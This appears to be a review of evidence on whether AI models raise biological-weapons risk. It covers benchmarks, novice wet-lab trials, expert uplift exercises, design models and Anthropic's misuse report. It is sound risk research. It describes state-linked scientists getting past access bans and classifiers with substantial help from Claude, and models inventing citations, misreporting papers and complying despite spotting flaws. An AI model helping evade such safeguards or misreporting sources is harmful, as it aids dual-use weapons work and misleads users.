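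GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on the VCT, so models could still score higher. But the test is now of little use for the question companies first used it to answer, because every leading model scores far above the experts and another five points would change no decision. Models could also have learned to exploit clues in the wording of the answers. SecureBio wrote a second version to make such shortcuts harder, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that too, which suggests that shortcuts don't explain its result.

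Developers are replacing old questions with tasks that are harder to saturate. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model can't have read the answers during training. In another, an outside firm measured how much of a laboratory project the model could do by itself in simulation, using harmless organisms. Both tasks are closer to real work than multiple-choice questions, but 21 results are very few, and a simulated experiment can't fail in all the ways a real one can.

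Answering questions about a task is different from carrying it out, and adding new questions to a test won't change that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes VCT results, states that the test doesn't directly assess whether a model would agree to help with harm, whether anyone could carry out the model's advice, or how much the advice would improve a user's experiments. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected better access to information with success at the later stages of an attack, and they wanted researchers to examine the whole chain.

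In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefense for about 15 years, reviews the considerable gap between what these tests measure and an estimate of real danger. A benchmark score doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how often beginners fail at lab work.

Defenders of the tests can reply that knowledge is necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. A model that failed the VCT would be a poor tutor for anyone, so low scores were good evidence of safety in 2023. Models no longer score low, so that evidence is gone, but high scores are much weaker evidence of danger. Anthropic and OpenAI interpreted the scores roughly this way in 2025, and the scores can't support a stronger conclusion.

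Measuring the rest requires people working in a laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares Zhang's trial with another from the same month, in which beginners did physical laboratory work, and calls the two trials the most rigorous attempts yet to study the question empirically. Zhang's novices did far better on computer-based tasks when they had access to models, while the beginners in the laboratory gained much less, and possibly nothing.

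## Trials in the laboratory with beginners

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI changes what people can do in biology, ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of its type. It had 153 participants, compared with ten or fewer in earlier hands-on studies. They spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves the kinds of techniques scientists use to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

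### How the trial worked

Most participants (81%) were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but many knew some biology, so they were closer to the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold than to the general public.

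Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Everyone took a four-hour course on using models, then worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The only laboratory training they received was in safety. For each task they were given a goal but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The internet group could watch YouTube and read discussion forums, but firewalls blocked AI tools. Neither group could ask outsiders for help.

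The warm-up task was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette. The next three, the core tasks, were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA. The team used harmless stand-ins and kept the tasks unconnected, so that someone who completed them all would still have nothing dangerous. The virus causes no disease, can't copy itself unaided, and is simpler to make than influenza.

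The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team had registered its main measure in advance, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, so it couldn't pick a more striking one later. It lowered the standard for virus production after the study ended, but before it learned who was in which group, because the small amounts of DNA it had supplied made the original standard unrealistic.

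### What the two groups achieved

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues had assumed much higher rates when they decided how many people to recruit:

| Task | Internet alone | With models | Assumed, internet alone | Assumed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | – | – |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 53% | 58% |
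| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 42% | 63% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | – | – |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% | 40.4% |

Models helped most with growing cells and least with assembling DNA, the reverse of what the planners expected. Assembling DNA begins with choosing the right pieces and a way to join them, which people can do on paper. Growing cells depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group grew cells successfully without a mentor or a model.

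The difference between the groups in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059; the usual cutoff is 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, which was a statistically significant difference. Excluding people for poor attendance probably introduced little bias, because nearly equal numbers fell short in the two groups (13 and 12). A stronger reason for caution is that the team tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the greater likelihood of a chance finding. People with models also succeeded with cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

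Hong and colleagues split the tasks that followed the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead on 21 steps and behind only on finishing the DNA task. These 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. A statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

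### Why so few completions leave the main result uncertain

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two people could change the result. If two more people with models had finished, the completion rates would have been 7.8% with models and 6.6% without, which would have suggested that models helped slightly. The reported P value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to them about 76% of the time, not that models probably make no difference.

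The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was large enough to detect the difference its planners had assumed, but the success rate in the internet group was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from about 7% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

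Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical assumptions are right, the true figure has a 95% chance of lying in that range. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after the results were in, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

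Amodei said that by mid-2025 models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas. Given these ranges, a tripling now looks unlikely for beginners doing physical work. A doubling is still possible, though above the best estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the outcome with the predictions of experts and superforecasters, most of whom were surprised by it.

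Averages also don't show how much the participants differed. In the internet group, about nine people produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA. Five did both, though fewer than two would be expected to if success at one task were unrelated to success at the other. In the same group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed with cells. The danger from novices may therefore depend less on the average beginner than on a small number of unusually able ones, and the trial had far too few of them to measure how much a model helps them.

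### How participants used the models

People with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, although that is an obvious way to get help when an experiment goes wrong. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with access came to think the models were helping them less, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

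Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and models' high scores on expert tests. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while novices often don't know which follow-up questions to ask. The second is that participants may not have used the models well, in which case people with more practice would do better. But participants who used models more were not clearly more likely to succeed with cells, which is some evidence that more use would not have been enough.

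Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, also built the numerical model of attacks with viruses. In an account of the trial's lessons published by METR, an organization that tests AI models, he writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He warns that such trials measure an AI model and its user together, so they may understate what the model could do for someone who has learned to use it well.

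The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the team supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to join the steps into a complete project. But an attacker could work for much longer than 156 hours and ask other people for advice, and nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

### The reanalysis of the DNA task

The planners' expectations were most wrong for the DNA task. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find out why, and published their findings in November in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026).

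Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most people knew what to do but lacked the skill. But many of the 56 had requested some wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues examined each person's last attempt and found that 27 had used a wrong combination of pieces and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 with a workable plan.

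Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 had a plan that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. Bad plans were the most common problem, and they resulted partly from the models' frequent incorrect advice.

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. In the original count, the rate was 12 of 56, or 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit, because people who used the wrong pieces might also have made mistakes at the bench. Those with workable plans were probably also more careful or more able than the rest.

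Of those 29 people, 17 failed even though their plans could have worked, so hands-on skill still matters.

Bad advice from the models helps explain why they didn't improve results on this task, but the task was about as hard for the internet group, which had no models. In that group 18% succeeded, compared with 16% of the group with models.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse. Beginners write many such prompts, so handling them better could matter as much as better knowledge of biology. But both findings concern the advice, and nobody has yet shown that beginners who receive the better advice succeed more often.

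The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had noticed a similar weakness. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, models could find the DNA sequences for a design but struggled to complete it, for example by putting sequences in the wrong order. AISI also found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, but this result covers only written plans. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (tasks that involve handling physical samples) with a model's help. Without a control group's results, that statement doesn't establish that the model made them more likely to succeed. Over half of Active Site's internet group grew cells successfully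 without a model.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, ran a much smaller trial with ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day task in which participants had to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five people used only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each person could try twice.

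| Result | Internet alone | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with o1 did better in every row, but even the largest gap, on the first attempt, is weak evidence. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favor about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. This probably raised the success rate in both groups, and it makes the trial a poor guide to what a beginner could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the trial as a test of whether such studies are feasible.

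The pilot is more useful for what the scientists saw while designing it. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech, expecting beginners to prefer it to text. People found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, though some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. In *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia scientist argues that a confident mistake like this can lead people to improvise unsafely.

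In 2025, Anthropic ran a controlled laboratory test with eight people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the test as having found no evidence of uplift, but a test that small could easily miss a real effect. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

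### Is hands-on skill the barrier, or were the models too weak?

One explanation for the Active Site result is that information is no substitute for hands-on skill, a conclusion Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws from the Soviet program. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* makes a similar argument about current AI. The popularity of YouTube in both groups fits this explanation, since a video can show movements that are hard to describe in text. But it also suggests that people can pick up some tacit knowledge without a teacher present, and an attacker can watch YouTube too.

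The other explanation is that the models of mid-2025 gave too much bad advice and beginners could have done more with better models. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in order, or to recognize common failures, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse would require only the basic skills.

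The trial supports part of their case. Second Thoughts begins its account of tacit knowledge with moving liquid from one container to another, which about four in five participants learned to do accurately. Success rates were so low at first that on the second day the team relaxed the standard for moving on to other tasks, so most people evidently improved with practice. Most also managed to grow cells. But 94% of participants failed to complete three simplified tasks in the same eight weeks, so basic skills were far from sufficient. Jia and colleagues cite the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest to engineer new biological systems, as evidence that beginners can learn quickly. Those students usually work in teams with mentors, help that Active Site deliberately withheld.

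The reanalysis suggests that both explanations are partly right. In the DNA task, more people failed because of bad plans than because they couldn't carry out good ones, but both were common. The same can't be assumed to hold for virus production, where success was also rare and participants received the DNA ready-made.

### What a repeat with current models could show

A repeat of the 2025 trial appears to be under way or recently finished. MATS's *Active Site*, a call for fellows in an AI safety training program, says the nonprofit Active Site expects to have data from "a new 2026 novice uplift study," including conversations with models and laboratory notebooks. A job advertisement, Active Site's *Research Protocol Technician*, offered eight weeks of work in Cambridge, from September 24 to November 20, 2026, for four hours a day. The advertisement was probably for participants in the new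 trial, since its schedule closely matches the 2025 one. No results had appeared by early December. The AI company Reflection is also in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

Both explanations predict that current models will give more people a workable plan for a task like assembling DNA. The 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of how much that alone could achieve. If all 60 people who requested materials had had workable plans, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. The success rate would have been 32% in the group with models, compared with 18% in the group without. That would be a substantial gain, but about two-thirds of the group with models would still have failed.

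If hands-on skill is the main barrier, a repeat of the trial should show roughly that pattern, with better plans but little improvement in carrying them out, and only modest gains in growing cells and producing a virus. If weak models were the main problem, people using current models should also do better at the bench, because these models can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment or detect a mistake in time to correct it. The gap between the groups should then widen on every core task.

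However, comparing only the people with workable plans could be misleading. Better models would give good plans to less able participants, who might then fail at the lab work, so the success rate among people with good plans could drop even if the models' practical help had improved. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. Researchers could then give everyone a correct plan and measure separately how much a model helps them carry it out.

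A repeat of the trial would still leave out trained scientists, and *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI help for experts matters more and will come first. The results would also go out of date quickly. Righetti writes for METR that four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running, and he wants a similar trial about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but he thinks finding people who can run such trials well is a bigger obstacle than the money. He also argues that companies should build their safeguards before a trial finds large uplift, because safeguards take months to develop.

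## Help for trained scientists and AI tools that design genetic sequences

Trained scientists already have the practical skills that most beginners in Active Site's trial lacked, so some people expect AI to give dangerous help to skilled people before it gives much to novices. A biologist knows what to ask a model, can often tell when an answer is wrong, and can carry out a good plan in the laboratory. Biologists usually lack knowledge of other specialties, and models can provide at least some information about all of them.

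Anthropic's June 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5 support this view. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes a lot of scientific expertise, experience with language models and often several attempts. When users steered the model badly, its performance dropped quickly.

The usual reply is that trained scientists are few and seldom want to hurt anyone. Righetti's estimates of how often people would attempt a virus attack help show how much this matters. At those rates, 1 million biology PhDs with laboratory training would make 0.3 attempts a year, and 100 million science and engineering graduates would make 3. If 10% of the PhDs' attempts succeeded and 1% of the graduates' did, each group would succeed 0.03 times a year. The population figures and success rates here are invented.

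On those figures, doubling either group's success rate adds equally to the danger. A model that doubled only the PhDs' rate would make them the greater danger, even though they make a tenth as many attempts. But some experts need no help, as the FBI's account of the 2001 anthrax letters suggests. A model helps most when someone is competent in one field but stuck in another.

The reply is also weaker when applied to governments and organized groups, because they can recruit scientists who would never plan an attack themselves. Presumably very few of the Soviet program's staff would have become terrorists on their own.

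### Generalists against specialists

Anthropic's most striking evidence about skilled users comes from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Three specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the disease in question, and the other three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours and Claude Mythos 5 to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease that resisted one type of treatment.

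Independent experts graded the plans. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that without AI the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days to produce, with an average of 72.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the graders were right, the teams worked about 36 times faster than they would have without AI.

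Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five even if the two groups were equally good. The result is therefore little evidence that generalists were better. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it, and the 72.5 days are an estimate rather than a measured time.

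The ranking reversed when Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September. Two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but Anthropic reports that the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. The specialists still did better on small technical points, such as a drawback of combining several kinds of resistance that the model had failed to mention. The two exercises suggest that specialists with a model are at most modestly better than generalists with one, at least at writing plans.

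Anthropic used different tasks for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. A team with a bacteriophage expert wrote the highest-rated report. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from an estimated 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants across the two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

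The tasks were different, so the 15 days for Mythos 5.2 don't show that it is less useful than Mythos 5 was with its 72.5. The feasibility scores are more informative, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10. Producing a plan in two days instead of three weeks matters much less if experts doubt that the plan would work.

### Plans for a catastrophe

Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 directly on harmful tasks, with its usual safeguards removed. In one trial, five teams planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. They reported the least in acquisition and production, which must be completed before any release.

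According to Anthropic, stress-testing exposed critical gaps in every plan, so the plans were weaker than the teams' reports would suggest. All five teams also chose the same broad class of agent, which suggests that the model steered them toward one familiar answer. Anthropic doesn't mention any team that worked with the internet alone, so the uplift is the participants' own impression of how much the model helped. The earlier trial with Mythos Preview is better evidence that models improve such plans because it had a control group.

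In separate sessions, biodefense specialists guided the model through their own scenarios and rated most of them as largely feasible. Because they were grading their own work, this is weaker evidence than independent grading would be, but it fits the idea that expert users get more out of a model. The specialists found the model excellent at summarizing research and connecting different fields, and two biologists rated it as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist.

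They also found that the model tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and occasionally made errors that would ruin a project if nobody caught them. An outside team from the consulting firm Deloitte noticed that the model often identified a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

### Why Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2

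Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts that CB-2 describes, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models." It considered the model close to the threshold and thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

The crop exercise was the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. Several experts also said independently that it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. As evidence against, Anthropic gave the most weight to the model's lack of convincing new ideas and its poor strategic judgment. Mythos 5 was good at recombining published ideas but rarely had a new one that reviewers found convincing. It also accepted whatever plan the user proposed, promised too much, and missed how small errors add up over a long project. Anthropic could not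 build and test the biological designs, so it doesn't know whether they would have worked.

These are good reasons to doubt that the model could lead a weapons program. Anthropic also says that users need a lot of expertise to get the best from the model, but this is less reassuring because the well-funded team in its description of CB-2 would already have much of that expertise.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up the development of new biological weapons by well-funded expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success." That would probably have counted as significant help under CB-2 before its wording changed in May, though the old wording also set a higher bar for damage. Under the new wording, a model can help a great deal and still fall short of the threshold because it doesn't replace anyone.

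Anthropic relied on safeguards as well as the verdict. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that passed advanced biology questions to an older, weaker model, and offered Mythos 5's full biological abilities only to vetted users. In August it cut the blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company described the catastrophic risk from new weapons, even with protections in place, as low but higher than for any earlier model.

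### Later models and outside criticism

Mythos 5.1 was only modestly more capable, and Anthropic again found that it fell short. The company's experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert had yet given any model a 4.

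For the first time, scientists from Anthropic's fellowship program also took part. They tried to design a new or enhanced agent with the model's help, but their plans were only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had to rely on their own knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers.

Mythos 5 often invented citations. Mythos 5.1 rarely did, but it sometimes cited a real paper and misreported its findings. This newer error may well be more dangerous for users without training, who can check that a paper exists but are unlikely to notice a wrong summary without knowing the field.

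Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. It found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards. Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either. Anthropic again released a public version with strong biology safeguards, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) it invites biomedical research organizations to apply for the less restricted version.

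Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of these documents, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but objected to how Anthropic decides. He wrote that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes," and he wants it to explain what result would have changed its mind. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he isn't convinced it would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. In his earlier review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he complained of too much caution, calling the range of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model "sometimes comically" broad.

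The demand for a clear line is fair but hard to meet, because Anthropic's main doubts concern originality and judgment, and nobody has a good numerical test for either. The company could more easily increase the small number of judges. When three chemists rate a model and one disagrees completely with the others, a different choice of chemists could have produced a different result. Anthropic also published findings from METR on whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, but it published no comparable outside assessment on CB-2.

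The tests could also miss something because the experts worked with an early version of Mythos 5.1 that had its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses were worse in that version than in the finished model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in the verdict.

### How biological design models differ from chatbots

A biological design model learns patterns in sequences of DNA, RNA or proteins, much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Each letter in a sequence stands for a chemical building block. Scientists use the model to predict what a sequence will do, or to write one not found in nature.

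A chatbot can explain a known procedure to a beginner, but a design model outputs a string of letters, which means little to someone who doesn't know what to ask for or how to test the result. Design models therefore matter mostly because of what experts could do with them, so they are more relevant to CB-2 than to CB-1.

General-purpose models are starting to do some of the same work. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on two tasks from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, using unpublished data that the model could not have seen in training. In one task, the model received RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

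On average, Mythos 5's designs beat those of at least three-quarters of the people, and its predictions beat those of at least 90%. One of its eight attempts produced a better design than any person did. The people had two to three hours, and the model had a two-hour limit on its use of software tools. When Anthropic gave models a much longer limit and eight earlier attempts to learn from, most scores went up, so the standard test probably understates what a patient user could get from them.

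In the other task, the model had to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy would still form a complete outer shell. Mythos 5, by reasoning alone, did better than the simplest use of ESM-2, a specialized protein model, though an expert could presumably have got better results from ESM-2. Anthropic treats good results on both tasks as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences.

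### Viruses and proteins designed with AI

*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King et al., September 2025) describes how scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models called Evo to design complete genomes for new versions of a small virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, which could be useful against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

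These viruses infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Evo's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The team started from a natural virus that is one of the smallest and best understood. The experiment was the first to show that a model can write a whole working genome. It did not show that a model could do this for a larger virus, or make a virus able to spread from person to person.

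In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Proteins are simpler than viruses because they don't have to reproduce. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News. Specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

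Finding a protein that binds, or sticks, to its target is an early step in developing many medicines. A protein that binds may still have no useful or harmful effect in the body. The more important result for biological misuse is that a general model did much of a job that used to require a specialist with specialized software.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, could make design models easier to use. To use one well, a scientist normally has to write code, prepare data and decide which of many outputs to trust. An agent can do much of that from a request in plain English, and it may even be able to build such a model. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it reported that the model, with only high-level human guidance, had trained another that outperformed a model recently published in *Science* and was a hundredth of its size.

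Agents remove a barrier for the many people who know biology but can't program. They help people who lack both skills less, because those people would still have to judge the design and then make it. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can refuse a request or notice a suspicious pattern, but nobody can do that when someone runs an open-weight design model on a private computer.

### From a working design to a weapon

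A design on a computer is a prediction, and most of the predictions so far have been wrong. This was a minor problem for King and colleagues because they could make hundreds of candidates and test them safely on bacteria. Someone developing a weapon would have no test that was both safe and reliable. Experiments in cells or animals are only a rough guide to how an agent would behave in people, and they take equipment, time and staff, which make a secret program easier to discover.

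A weapon would also need several properties at once. In an invented example where a design has a 5% chance of getting each of three properties right, and the chances are independent, only one design in 8,000 would have all three. Better models would improve those odds, but progress on one property can make the combination seem closer than it is. The weapon would then have to be produced and released, and much simpler programs have failed at those stages. Even the Soviet program's work on engineered agents never got past the exploratory stage.

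A modern program with AI might get further in less time, but it would still need laboratories and skilled staff, so design tools add most to the danger from states and well-funded groups. Vetting customers does little to stop a government that can steal the model. Anthropic wrote in June that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, though it did not think any state was making this a priority.

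## What companies have found in real use

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that scientists with suspected ties to foreign governments had been using Claude for research that could also support biological weapons development. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers misuse it acted against between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking to fake dating apps. Five of the cases concern biology, and none of the five involved Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model.

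### The five biological cases

All five users appeared to be working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and wrote that it does "not assert that they intended harm." The first two cases involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. This research can help scientists recognize dangerous natural strains and develop vaccines, but it can also make a pathogen more dangerous.

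| Type of research | Apparent user | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function work on a mosquito-borne virus | Civilian researchers planning work at a military institute | Classifier blocked a grant application; Claude later edited research documents |
| Gain-of-function work on bird flu | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Mostly clerical help, from Anthropic's weakest models |
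| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | An applicant from a state-associated disease laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms, with the stated aim of new medicines | A scientist in a state-supported program | Helped build a catalog and a design tool |
| Redesign of toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes | A scientist in a national research program | Helped with the research and with progress reports |

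Anthropic was suspicious of the circumstances as well as the research topics. In the first case, it was worried about the military institute. In the fifth, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. The users had also got around Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries, which is the only reason Anthropic gives for closing the accounts in the last two cases.

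The company banned the accounts it found and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also informed other AI companies and government authorities. The scientists in that case had used Claude through an outside platform, and the platform's operator returned to Claude within days of the ban. The research continued, and Claude helped edit documents about it.

The safeguards worked best in the second case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers on the better models restricted the work to two weak ones. Anthropic thinks Claude's help was limited.

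In the third case, Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. Its classifiers allowed this because the application focused on weakening the virus. They also mostly allowed the last two projects, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic didn't publish how many. It concluded that state-linked scientists routinely evade its controls to do dual-use research, but that these cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude."

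### Foiled plots, or scientists avoiding a ban?

Many headlines were more dramatic. Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, opens with "several potential plots," although Volz explains in the next paragraph that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. CBS News included the word "possible" in the full headline of *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, but Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* and Leong's (2026) *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* did not.

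These headlines exaggerate the danger, since Anthropic never established that anyone was trying to build a weapon. The word "blocked" also exaggerates the company's success, because in at least three of the five cases Claude gave substantial help before Anthropic closed the accounts.

In the CNN story *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips describes all 35 research efforts as potentially concerning, although Anthropic called most of them ordinary. The story also quotes the line "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" in its account of the biology cases, but that line comes from Anthropic's section on hacking. The biology cases don't support it, because every user in them was a scientist.

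Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read Anthropic's findings before publication, told the Times that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, called the findings real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

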